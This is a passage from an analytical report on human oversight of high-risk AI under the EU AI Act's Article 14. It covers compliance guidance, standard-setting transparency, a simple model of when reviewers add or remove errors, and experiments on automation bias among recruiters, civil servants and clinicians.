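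1. The deployer writes down what its own process needs under each of the other high-risk requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity. The provider builds the system to match, and the deployer runs acceptance tests.
2. The provider supplies an interface through which both technical and non-technical staff can monitor the system in use.
3. Both set up a governance model. This includes a team of managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, regular risk assessments, and training followed by a check on what staff have learned.
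4. The provider builds the "forced error" mode, and the deployer uses it to see whether staff notice deliberate mistakes.
5. The deployer decides how much autonomy the system has. The provider supplies the controls for that level and a way to shut the system down.

AESIA goes further than the Act on autonomy. It usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, and it discourages letting the system act first with a human on the loop, because the harm may be hard to reverse. In its medical example, a doctor approves each dose that an insulin pump proposes. That is difficult to apply to the many pumps already in use that adjust insulin every few minutes. Validating every action is feasible in the benefits office, but it puts the caseworker in the position where automation bias is most likely.

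The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that could help to show compliance. Sixteen concern the requirements of other articles, eight are interface manuals, four describe the level of autonomy and the means of interrupting the system, and three describe governance. The remaining entry is for manuals that describe the forced-error function.

None of the 32 documents on the list records how people performed, so a provider could produce them all and still have no evidence that anyone can catch the system's mistakes. It would do better to add the results of its tests. For example, if twenty caseworkers each review fifty trial claims containing five planted errors, and together catch 62 of the 100, an authority can judge that result and ask why they missed 38 and what the provider changed afterwards.

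### Article 14 as a list of questions

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, by researchers in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, breaks Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items, with 488 questions for a provider to answer. Its test case is a recruitment tool, built on another company's large language model, that reads CVs, scores applicants and produces a shortlist.

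One question under Article 14(4)(c) is what information and interpretability tools the provider gives overseers so that they can interpret the output properly. Suppose a hiring tool built on a language model gives an applicant for a store manager's job 64 out of 100. The provider could rerun the CV without its two-year career break and show the personnel officer that the score rises to 73. She would then know that the break lowered the score, and she could decide that it shouldn't. The provider can do this even with a closed model, whose developer keeps its inner workings secret. With an open model, the provider could also trace which parts of the CV influenced the internal representation from which the tool computes the score.

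The provider would have to document the results of such techniques, so a promise that the tool is "explainable" would not be enough. But the evidence the paper lists for this question concerns what the tool displays and includes no test of whether personnel officers who see the explanation make better decisions.

The paper's questions on other articles are also relevant to Article 14. Under the article on record-keeping, the provider must say which outputs or patterns it treats as signs of a risk. It might set an alert for whenever shortlisting rates for two language groups differ by more than five percentage points. If an update leaves the tool shortlisting 20% of native speakers and 12% of other applicants, the alert goes off. This helps meet the duty in Article 14(4)(a) to enable overseers to detect anomalies.

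The same paragraph requires that overseers can understand the system's limitations. The relevant question is whether the instructions describe the characteristics and limits of the provider's input, validation and test data. If the provider tested only typed CVs in Italian and English, the instructions should say so. The officer then knows to read for herself any CV that is photographed or in Romanian.

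Some of the toolkit's questions are hard to answer because the provider doesn't control the language model. The model's developer must give the AI Office and national authorities detailed technical documentation, but companies that build on the model are entitled only to a shorter version. An authority may therefore know more about the model than the company that has to prove its recruitment tool complies. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and help needed, but the smaller one may have little bargaining power. The researchers have yet to evaluate the toolkit empirically, so nobody knows whether answering all 488 questions leads providers to build systems that people oversee better.

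### What the deployer must describe

Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 mainly covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The benefits office therefore has to do this assessment, unlike the supermarket chain.

The AI Office published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments on 16 November 2026, with input from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questionnaire follows Article 27(1), and deployers will have to use it once it is final. Deployers must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, whom it may affect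 and how it could harm those people. Article 27(1)(e) requires them to describe how they will implement human oversight according to the provider's instructions. They must also say what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

In the oversight part, the benefits office could state that twelve caseworkers handle 900 claims a week, with 25 minutes for each, and that two senior colleagues re-examine 5% of refusals. This would be more useful than "a caseworker reviews every recommendation" because an authority could compare the details with the office's records a year later.

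The office must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update them if the circumstances change. But it does the assessment before using the system, so it can only describe the oversight it plans. The AI Office is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to try it on their own systems. That trial could usefully test whether offices with weak oversight can fill in the form as easily as those with good oversight.

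### Should private bodies make these choices?

The oversight standard will affect how many wrong refusals a benefits office catches. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained about JTC 21, the committee drafting the standard, to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It said that the committee's membership, the interests its experts represent and the minutes of its meetings are not public. In a letter opening her inquiry, the Ombudsman also recorded the group's claim that big technology companies dominate the committee.

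In James Elliott Construction (2016), the EU Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The group argues from the Court's later Public.Resource.Org judgment that openness and transparency must therefore apply to these standards. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients.

In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process closely and check the finished standards, but it called standardisation a "private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but do not vote or draft standards. CEN and CENELEC report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the law's requirements,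 but it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of one that does.

In April, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho (2026), asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to demand more transparency from the standards bodies. On 27 November she asked the Commission to act, as the title of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates.

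The process is partly open. During a public enquiry, anyone in a country that belongs to CEN and CENELEC can comment, and trade unions follow the committee's work and publish a newsletter about it. But ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, so outsiders who comment on a draft do not know who argued for what.

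The Commission's final check does not fully answer the complaint. The subclause on automation bias could satisfy Article 14 by requiring either a trial with thirty caseworkers or a short test by the provider's own staff. The committee would choose between them, and the claimants affected would have no seat on it. Confidentiality may help experts compromise, but that is a weak reason to conceal whom they work for. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission's services replied that they held no documents showing them. Without that information, it is hard to see how the Commission can judge whether the committee is balanced.

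## Theories of when human oversight reduces errors

The Act contains no test of whether an overseer makes a system's decisions better or worse. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) base their definition of effectiveness on the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They consider an overseer effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

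### What an overseer needs

Causal power means that the overseer's actions can change the system or its effects. A caseworker who can enter "grant" has no causal power if the payment software doesn't act on her entry. Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it, though she doesn't need to understand the whole system.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Somebody who has barely slept may lack it, and so may somebody who watches a fleet of self-driving cars all day, if so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. Having fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce risk and gives suitable weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly.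 He may have the power, knowledge and self-control to oversee the system, but his oversight does harm because of his intentions.

They match the abilities in Article 14(4) to these conditions roughly as follows:

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Condition it supports |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Epistemic access |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control |
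| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Causal power and self-control |
| (e) Intervene in or stop the system | Causal power and self-control |

The Act has almost no equivalent of fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that its fines encourage good behaviour, but companies pay the fines, so they affect an overseer only through her employer. The employer may even give her a reason not to do the job well. If a personnel officer can correct an unfair shortlist only by inviting candidates who look weaker, the correction conflicts with her duty to find the best candidates. If she must file a report every time she overrides the system, she may let doubtful outputs pass.

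Motivation also depends on the work itself. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study involved only four workshops, but it seems plausible that few people would stay conscientious for long in such a job.

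The four conditions also show a gap in Article 14(4), which mentions interpreting a system's output but not its input. If the benefits system reads a quarterly income of €3,000 as a monthly one, its recommendation to refuse is reasonable given the wrong figure. The caseworker needs to see that figure to catch the mistake.

However, the definition is incomplete as a test of whether oversight works. It requires "sufficient" knowledge and causal power, but Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is sufficient because this varies with the context. A caseworker could know a great deal about benefits law and still introduce more mistakes than she removes, so testing whether her oversight works requires counting both.

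### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why an overseer's knowledge may decline once a system is in use. She wrote about industries such as chemical processing, where operators had begun to supervise automatic controls. Engineers automated the work partly because they considered operators unreliable, but they left operators the tasks they didn't know how to automate. They also expected operators to take over when the controls failed.

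Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than routine operation because something abnormal has usually happened. But skills fade without use, and automation has removed the routine work through which operators used to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

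In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) see the same dilemma in current AI systems, because using them may undermine the expertise needed to oversee them. A caseworker who assessed claims herself for ten years can probably recognise an odd recommendation, but a successor who has only reviewed recommendations may not have learned what an ordinary claim looks like. Because the caseworker still reads files, she should lose less practice than the water company's operator, who may go months without adjusting the pressure by hand.

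Feedback could help a caseworker learn, but decision systems often provide little. A caseworker who refuses a claim may never find out whether she was right. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" partly for this reason in *Humanwashing*. In a real control loop, an operator sends an instruction to a machine and sensors show what happened next.

### Detecting errors as signal detection

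Langer, Baum and Schlicker's *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) analyses the overseer's task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting an aircraft on a noisy radar screen. In the benefits office, each recommendation makes the caseworker more or less suspicious. Wrong recommendations usually raise more suspicion than correct ones, but not always, because some errors look plausible and some correct refusals look strange.

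A human overseer's performance depends on her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, and her response bias, which is how readily she reports an error given the evidence she sees. If she becomes readier to report errors without becoming more sensitive, she catches more errors but also overrides more correct recommendations.

Too many warnings about automation bias can backfire in this way. Showing caseworkers the payslip next to the income that the system read from it should improve their sensitivity, because it gives them better evidence. According to Gaube and colleagues, sensitivity depends on whether the relevant cues are available, whether overseers notice them, and whether they interpret them correctly. A provider that finds its overseers are missing errors can check which of these conditions is not met.

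How suspicious a person should be of an AI's advice depends on which of them is more accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection theory to people who receive AI advice. In its model, a neutral bias is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. Accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate, but can make them worse when the person is more accurate.

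Langer and colleagues extend the approach from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, which requires first choosing a standard of fairness. In the earlier hiring example, the shortlist was unfair by the provider's 80% threshold but arguably unremarkable to a personnel officer. Until the provider and the officer agree on a standard, nobody can say whether she missed an error or was right to leave the shortlist alone.

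### A simple test of whether oversight helps

The signal detection account leads to a simple calculation. Let *e* be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. The overseer corrects a share *d* of these errors, and she makes wrongful overrides in a share *f* of the cases where the system was right. Two kinds of error remain: those she fails to correct, *e*(1 − *d*), and those she introduces, (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is therefore:

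*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Oversight reduces errors only if this is lower than *e*, which means that the errors she corrects, *ed*, must outnumber those she introduces, (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

Suppose a caseworker corrects 60% of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct recommendations, so that *d*/*f* is 12. If the system is wrong in 10% of claims, her review reduces errors only if *d*/*f* exceeds 9. It does, and the error rate falls to 8.5%. If the system is wrong in only 1% of claims, *d*/*f* would have to exceed 99, so her review raises the error rate to 5.35%.

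Out of 1,000 claims, the more accurate system gets 10 wrong, and she corrects 6 of them. But she also overrides about 50 of the 990 correct recommendations. She is as skilled as before, but she has far fewer errors to find and slightly more correct recommendations to override by mistake. With these values of *d* and *f*, she reduces errors only if the system gets more than about 7.7% of claims wrong.

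The same calculation illustrates Bainbridge's point. If lack of practice reduces the share of errors that the caseworker corrects from 60% to 40%, her review would raise the error rate from 10% to 10.5%, whereas before it lowered the rate slightly.

She could also demand stronger evidence before overriding. The next table shows the effect if her sensitivity stayed the same. It uses the textbook assumption that her suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones. The figures are again illustrative.

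| How readily she overrides | Errors corrected | Wrongful overrides | System wrong in 10% of claims | System wrong in 1% of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readily | 60% | 5% | falls to 8.5% | rises to 5.35% |
| Cautiously | 33% | 1% | falls to 7.6% | rises to 1.66% |
| Very rarely | 12% | 0.1% | falls to 8.9% | falls to 0.98% |

Moderate caution works best with the less accurate system. With the more accurate one, the overseer reduces errors only by accepting nearly all of its outputs, and even then only very slightly.

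Parliament seems to have seen the danger of wrongful intervention. It proposed an exception to the stop function for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm performance, as Laux (2023) notes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. The final Article 14 contains no such exception, but the general duty to make oversight effective at reducing risk may still require a provider to consider wrongful overrides.

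Among other simplifications, the calculation treats every claim as equally difficult, although a caseworker may be excellent at spotting misread payslips and very poor at cases involving self-employment. It also assumes that an office can measure *d* and *f*, which requires knowing the right answers. Experiments are needed to show whether real overseers come close to these values.

### When one kind of mistake costs more

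Missed errors and wrongful overrides often do different amounts of harm. If a missed error does *k* times as much harm, the condition becomes *d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/(*ke*). With the system that is wrong in 1% of claims, the caseworker from the first example does more good than harm if *k* is above 8.25. A hospital might set *k* that high for a system that looks for bleeding in brain scans, because missing a bleed can kill the patient while a false alarm may only lead to another scan.

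In the benefits office, whether the caseworker's review does more good than harm depends on which decisions she reviews. Suppose that 10% of the system's refusals and 10% of its grants are wrong, and that wrongly refusing a family does twice as much harm as wrongly paying one. When she reviews refusals, a missed error leaves a family without support, while a wrongful override costs the office money. Here *k* is 2, so her review helps if the ratio is above 4.5. When she reviews grants, a missed error costs the office money, while a wrongful override takes support away from a family entitled to it. Here *k* is one half, so the ratio must exceed 18, and the same caseworker does more harm than good because hers is lower.

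An office that weighs mistakes this way should have her review only the refusals. Somebody has to decide how bad each mistake is. That judgement is as much political as technical, and the provider is poorly placed to make it for every office that buys the system.

### Reviewing only flagged cases

An office can also limit the overseer's review to cases where the system is more likely to be wrong. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring tool that identifies applicants whom the system evidently assessed fairly, so the overseer has fewer cases to examine. They also cite classifiers that produce a set of possible answers. The system acts alone if the set contains one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several.

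Suppose the benefits system is wrong in 1% of 10,000 claims, and software flags 80 of the 100 errors along with 5% of the correct recommendations. The caseworker reviews only the 575 flagged claims, about 14% of which contain an error. At her usual rates, she corrects 48 errors and introduces about 25. The office ends up with about 77 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if she reviewed no claims and 535 if she reviewed all of them.

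The inequality still applies, but *e* is now the error rate among flagged cases, so whether review reduces errors depends on how accurately the software flags them. If it flagged 10% of correct recommendations instead of 5%, the caseworker would introduce slightly more errors than she corrected. If it flagged claims at random, she would still introduce more errors than she corrected, but in fewer cases.

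The calculation also assumes that she behaves the same way when she knows the software has flagged a claim. She might treat the flag as proof that something is wrong and override too often. The 20 errors that the software didn't flag will go through unreviewed, so the office needs another way to find them, such as re-examining a random sample afterwards.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

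In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) criticizes governments for adopting oversight rules without checking whether people can do what the rules expect. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world on public-sector algorithms, including the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight functions these policies give them.

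His second criticism, which follows from the first, is that human oversight gives a false sense of security if the official can't correct the algorithm. Governments want the consistency of algorithms, but people object to rigid software making decisions about their lives. Putting an official in charge of the final decision seems to offer both consistency and individual judgement. An agency can therefore adopt a faulty tool because a human supervises it, and when the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the human.

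Two experiments on court decisions support the idea that nominal oversight makes an algorithm more acceptable. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. Review eliminated the difference among White and conservative participants but only reduced it among Black liberals. The study measured perceptions of fairness, so it can't show that officials adopt worse algorithms as a result, but it does show why people might accept them if officials did.

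Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it should justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It must then publish this justification and wait for public review and approval. An agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with oversight.

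The Act requires testing before sale and, for some deployers, a fundamental rights impact assessment, but it doesn't require a benefits office to publish proof that its own caseworkers catch errors or to obtain public approval.

Requiring evidence seems right, but the agency needs to test caseworkers alone, the system alone, and caseworkers using the system, and to repeat the tests when the software or the staff change. Suppose caseworkers alone get 12% of claims wrong, the system alone gets 1% wrong, and caseworkers using the system get 5.35% wrong. The agency could truthfully report that the system reduces caseworkers' errors, but it might not notice that the system makes fewer errors without them.

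*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a choice between simple checklists that may be ineffective and empirical testing that takes a lot of resources in each setting. A small town may not be able to run a proper trial alone, but towns that use the same system could share one. Public approval is a weaker safeguard, because people may approve a system with almost no real oversight if they are as easily reassured as the participants in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

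### Institutions that expect overseers to fail

Laux agrees with Green that the problem is one of institutional design, but he focuses on how to organise oversight so that it works even when overseers are unreliable. He draws on a theory of democracy in which citizens can reasonably trust a government because its institutions assume that officials may fail or abuse their power. Elections and courts are examples of this institutionalised distrust.

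He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who help determine the initial decision, from second-degree overseers, who review or correct it afterwards. A caseworker is a first-degree overseer, and an auditor who examines last month's refusals is a second-degree one. Either may lack competence or have bad incentives. The caseworker may not understand irregular incomes, or may fear that overriding the system will hurt her appraisal. The auditor may be unable to read the system's logs, or may hope for more work from its vendor.

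To guard against this, Laux proposes six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. In a benefits office, this could mean that auditors serve fixed terms, that several people decide whether to keep using the system, and that no single body both runs the system and judges its results. Claimants could challenge decisions in court, and the office would publish the audit findings and its reasons for using the system.

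These arrangements don't guarantee that errors fall. Several people can share the same blind spot, and a second reviewer can wrongly override the system just as the first can. The advantage of these arrangements over Green's proposal is that they keep operating after the system has been approved, when skills fade and the software changes. An office could do both, by proving that its oversight works before launch and appointing auditors to check that it still does.

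Gaube and colleagues turn the idea of distributed oversight into a practical framework. They judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and divide it into at least three layers:

- In the real-time layer, overseers correct individual outputs or stop the system. A radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient.
- In the systemic layer, people look at results across many cases and retrain the system or change how staff use it. A developer might notice that its accuracy is declining.
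- In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual obligations. A hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to require retraining.

People in one layer can pass a problem to another. If the radiologist keeps finding the same error, she can report it to the developer as well as correcting it. The framework includes a template for recording who monitors what and who may intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that each of two designated overseers would leave the responsibility to the other. The trials did not measure whether using the template reduces errors.

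The systemic layer has an advantage because fixing the system reduces *e* for everyone without wrongly overriding individual outputs. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which physicians appeared to have difficulty detecting malfunctions. It suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed to find such faults because they can monitor many cases and don't have to treat patients under time pressure.

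However, success in one layer can undermine another. Suppose an auditor finds that the benefits system misreads weekly wages, and a repair cuts its error rate from 10% to 6%. The caseworker from the first example, who used to reduce errors, now raises the rate from 6% to about 7.1%. Whoever runs the systemic layer therefore has to measure the overseers as well as the system, and change what the overseers review when their effect on errors changes.

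### Accountability and dignity

People also value human oversight for reasons other than making mistakes fewer or less harmful. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, lists justifying decisions, respecting the dignity of those affected and being the accountable party among the roles that a human in the loop may play. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise counts fairness and accountability among the outcomes that effective oversight should improve.

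Someone who is refused income support may want a person to listen to them, explain the refusal and consider whether their case is exceptional. They may reasonably object to having software handle their case entirely, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person would. This argument has some legal support, because Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights, and the first of these in the EU's Charter is human dignity.

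Accountability, though, requires more than a name on a letter. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A caseworker who has 40 seconds per claim and cannot check the system's figures doesn't meet these conditions, so holding her accountable for the system's errors would make her a scapegoat.

*Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crash felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link to the crash than those who had a choice. So an office that wants accountability has to give its caseworkers much of what they would need to reduce errors, including real options and enough information to choose between them.

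Dignity is a better reason for keeping a caseworker involved when she does not improve accuracy, but her involvement can also add errors. In the example of the system that is wrong in 1% of claims, having a caseworker review every claim leads to about 43 more wrong decisions per 1,000. Some of these wrongly refuse money to families who need it, which does not respect their dignity. An office could avoid many of these errors by letting the system make the initial decisions, where the law allows it, and giving every claimant the right to speak to a caseworker who can explain the result and change it. Caseworkers would then spend their time on people who believe the system got their case wrong and can explain why.

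## Experiments on detecting errors, overriding and taking over

Experiments can measure how many of a system's errors people correct and how many new ones they introduce, because experimenters choose the cases and know the right answers. A benefits office can rarely count these for its caseworkers, because it rarely knows the right answer to every claim. Experimenters can also give a system's advice to some participants and let others decide alone.

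Researchers have run such experiments with recruiters, civil servants, doctors and members of the public. People who receive a system's advice often do worse than the system would have done alone. Some studies attribute this to people accepting bad advice too easily, others to people rejecting good advice.

### Hiring and lending with a biased system

The experiment closest to Article 14 comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

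The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and played a game in which they received a loan of 100 points that grew to 300, then decided how much to repay. Recruiters tried to pick people who had done many sums, and bankers tried to pick people who had repaid a lot. These professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

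About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and graded men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

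The table shows how the chosen applicants performed on average, and how the AI's preferred applicants would have performed.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid, bankers' choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid, AI's choices | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums done, recruiters' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums done, AI's choices | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The professionals did no better than chance without AI, and they still did no better with it because they mostly disregarded it. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

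Bankers with the generic AI lost about ten points per loan this way, while recruiters with the fair AI lost very little, since its preferred applicants did 61.2 sums and the average applicant did 61. The AI's advantage may also look larger than it was. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues explain that they trained and validated the models on the same 528 people, without a separate test set, and acknowledge that this may overstate how well the models would do with new applicants.

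The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic AI, which was discriminatory. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women, and this effect came mainly from male professionals. The generic AI also led participants to choose fewer Italians. The fair AI did not take nationality into account, but it did not remove German participants' bias against Italians.

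The generic AI's errors all went in the same direction, so people could ignore most of its advice and still discriminate because of it. If advice changes only five choices in a hundred, and nearly all five go against women, women as a group lose out even though each recruiter has mostly used her own judgement. An authority that looked only at how often recruiters agreed with the system might conclude that they were independent and miss the discrimination.

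Asking the recruiters wouldn't help much either. Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. Those with the discriminatory AI rated it just as fair as the others rated the fair one, even though the researchers had told them in advance what each AI did.

Participants followed advice from the fair and unfair AI equally often, but did not follow either very much. The Commission's two summaries of these results are therefore consistent, although they sound contradictory. The EU Policy Lab, the unit that ran the study, first wrote that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice (EU Policy Lab, 2024), and later that they were just as likely to follow advice from an unfair AI as from a fair one (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

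Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because people often give too little weight to human advice too, and no group received the same advice from a human expert. Participants who had no AI chose no better than chance, so some of the low agreement may also reflect an unfamiliar task.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. This is a problem for Article 14, because an overseer who thinks protecting applicants is somebody else's job doesn't meet Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions.

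### Advice that fits what people already believe

*Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that compared algorithmic advice with human advice. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer to advice because it comes from a machine, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

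In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, it made no significant difference to whether participants followed advice if it came from an algorithm or an expert. The second experiment also tested selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it doesn't. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher being assessed belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This effect did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from an expert.

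Selective adherence is a particular problem for human oversight. Suppose a benefits system wrongly recommends refusing 5% of claims from native-born applicants and 5% from immigrants. If the caseworker corrects most of the errors in the first group but few in the second, the office discriminates even though the software did not, and testing the software alone would not reveal this.

The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants, the group most like the Act's overseers. It again found no automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing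 the result. Alternatively, civil servants may be less prone to selective adherence, or the earlier finding may have been less robust than it looked.

*‘Just like I thought’* describes a related pattern among Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system when these matched their intuitive judgement. This is more general than stereotyping, since an officer's intuition may rest on years of good experience. But it limits what oversight can do, because an officer who accepts advice only when he already agrees with it can stop some of the system's errors but won't use the system to correct his own.

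### Risk scores for defendants and borrowers

Ben Green's scepticism about oversight policies draws partly on experiments he ran with Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked 554 people recruited online to predict whether real American defendants, if released before trial, would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Only some participants saw a risk assessment algorithm's score.

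The score improved people's predictions, but those who saw it still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone. They also could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own, which an overseer has to do when deciding whether to override. Participants were more inclined to raise their estimate of risk in response to the score when the defendant was Black, and to lower it when the defendant was white.

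Green and Chen then studied decisions as well as predictions, which matters because a judge has to weigh more than risk. For example, she may release a defendant who is moderately likely to miss a hearing if detention would make him lose his job. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), they had 2,140 members of the public decide whether to release defendants or grant government home-improvement loans.

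Seeing a risk score changed how much weight people gave to risk. In the bail cases, participants became more sensitive to differences in risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, they became more cautious, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. Participants' predictions improved, but the change in priorities cancelled out some of the benefit.

This kind of harm is hard to fit into Article 14 because no output was wrong, so there was nothing to override. A caseworker who sees "refuse, 0.82" on every screen may gradually become stricter in cases where the law leaves room for judgement, and neither she nor her manager could point to a single mistake. However, the participants in both studies were lay people, and judges or loan officers with settled habits may shift less.

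### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine provides the clearest evidence of automation bias, partly because a scan or test often shows what the right answer was. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians examine MRI scans of 200 knees for a torn ligament, each working both with and without AI. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI to automation bias.

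*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites this figure as an example of Article 14's safeguard against automation bias failing. Bauer runs a compliance firm, and the paper is mainly about contractual penalties. The percentage is a share of a small number of errors. AI raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, so in 1,000 readings they would make about 128 errors without AI and 36 with it. About 16 of those 36 would come from automation bias. The bias affected clinicians at every level of experience, but on this task the advice prevented far more mistakes than it caused.

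The results look worse when researchers plant errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level got about 80% right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

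That comparison shows how the radiologists' results differed between good and bad advice, but not how they would have done alone. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) included such a baseline in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with X-rays and test results. When the clinicians worked alone, 73% of their diagnoses were correct. Advice from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. A biased model might diagnose pneumonia because the patient was over 80.

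Biased advice therefore lowered accuracy about four times as much as ordinary advice raised it. If the same figures held in a hospital, the advice would reduce accuracy overall once the model gave biased predictions in more than about a fifth of cases. Few hospitals would knowingly buy a model that bad, but they might buy one that is excellent on average and biased for patients over 80. The harm would then fall on those patients.

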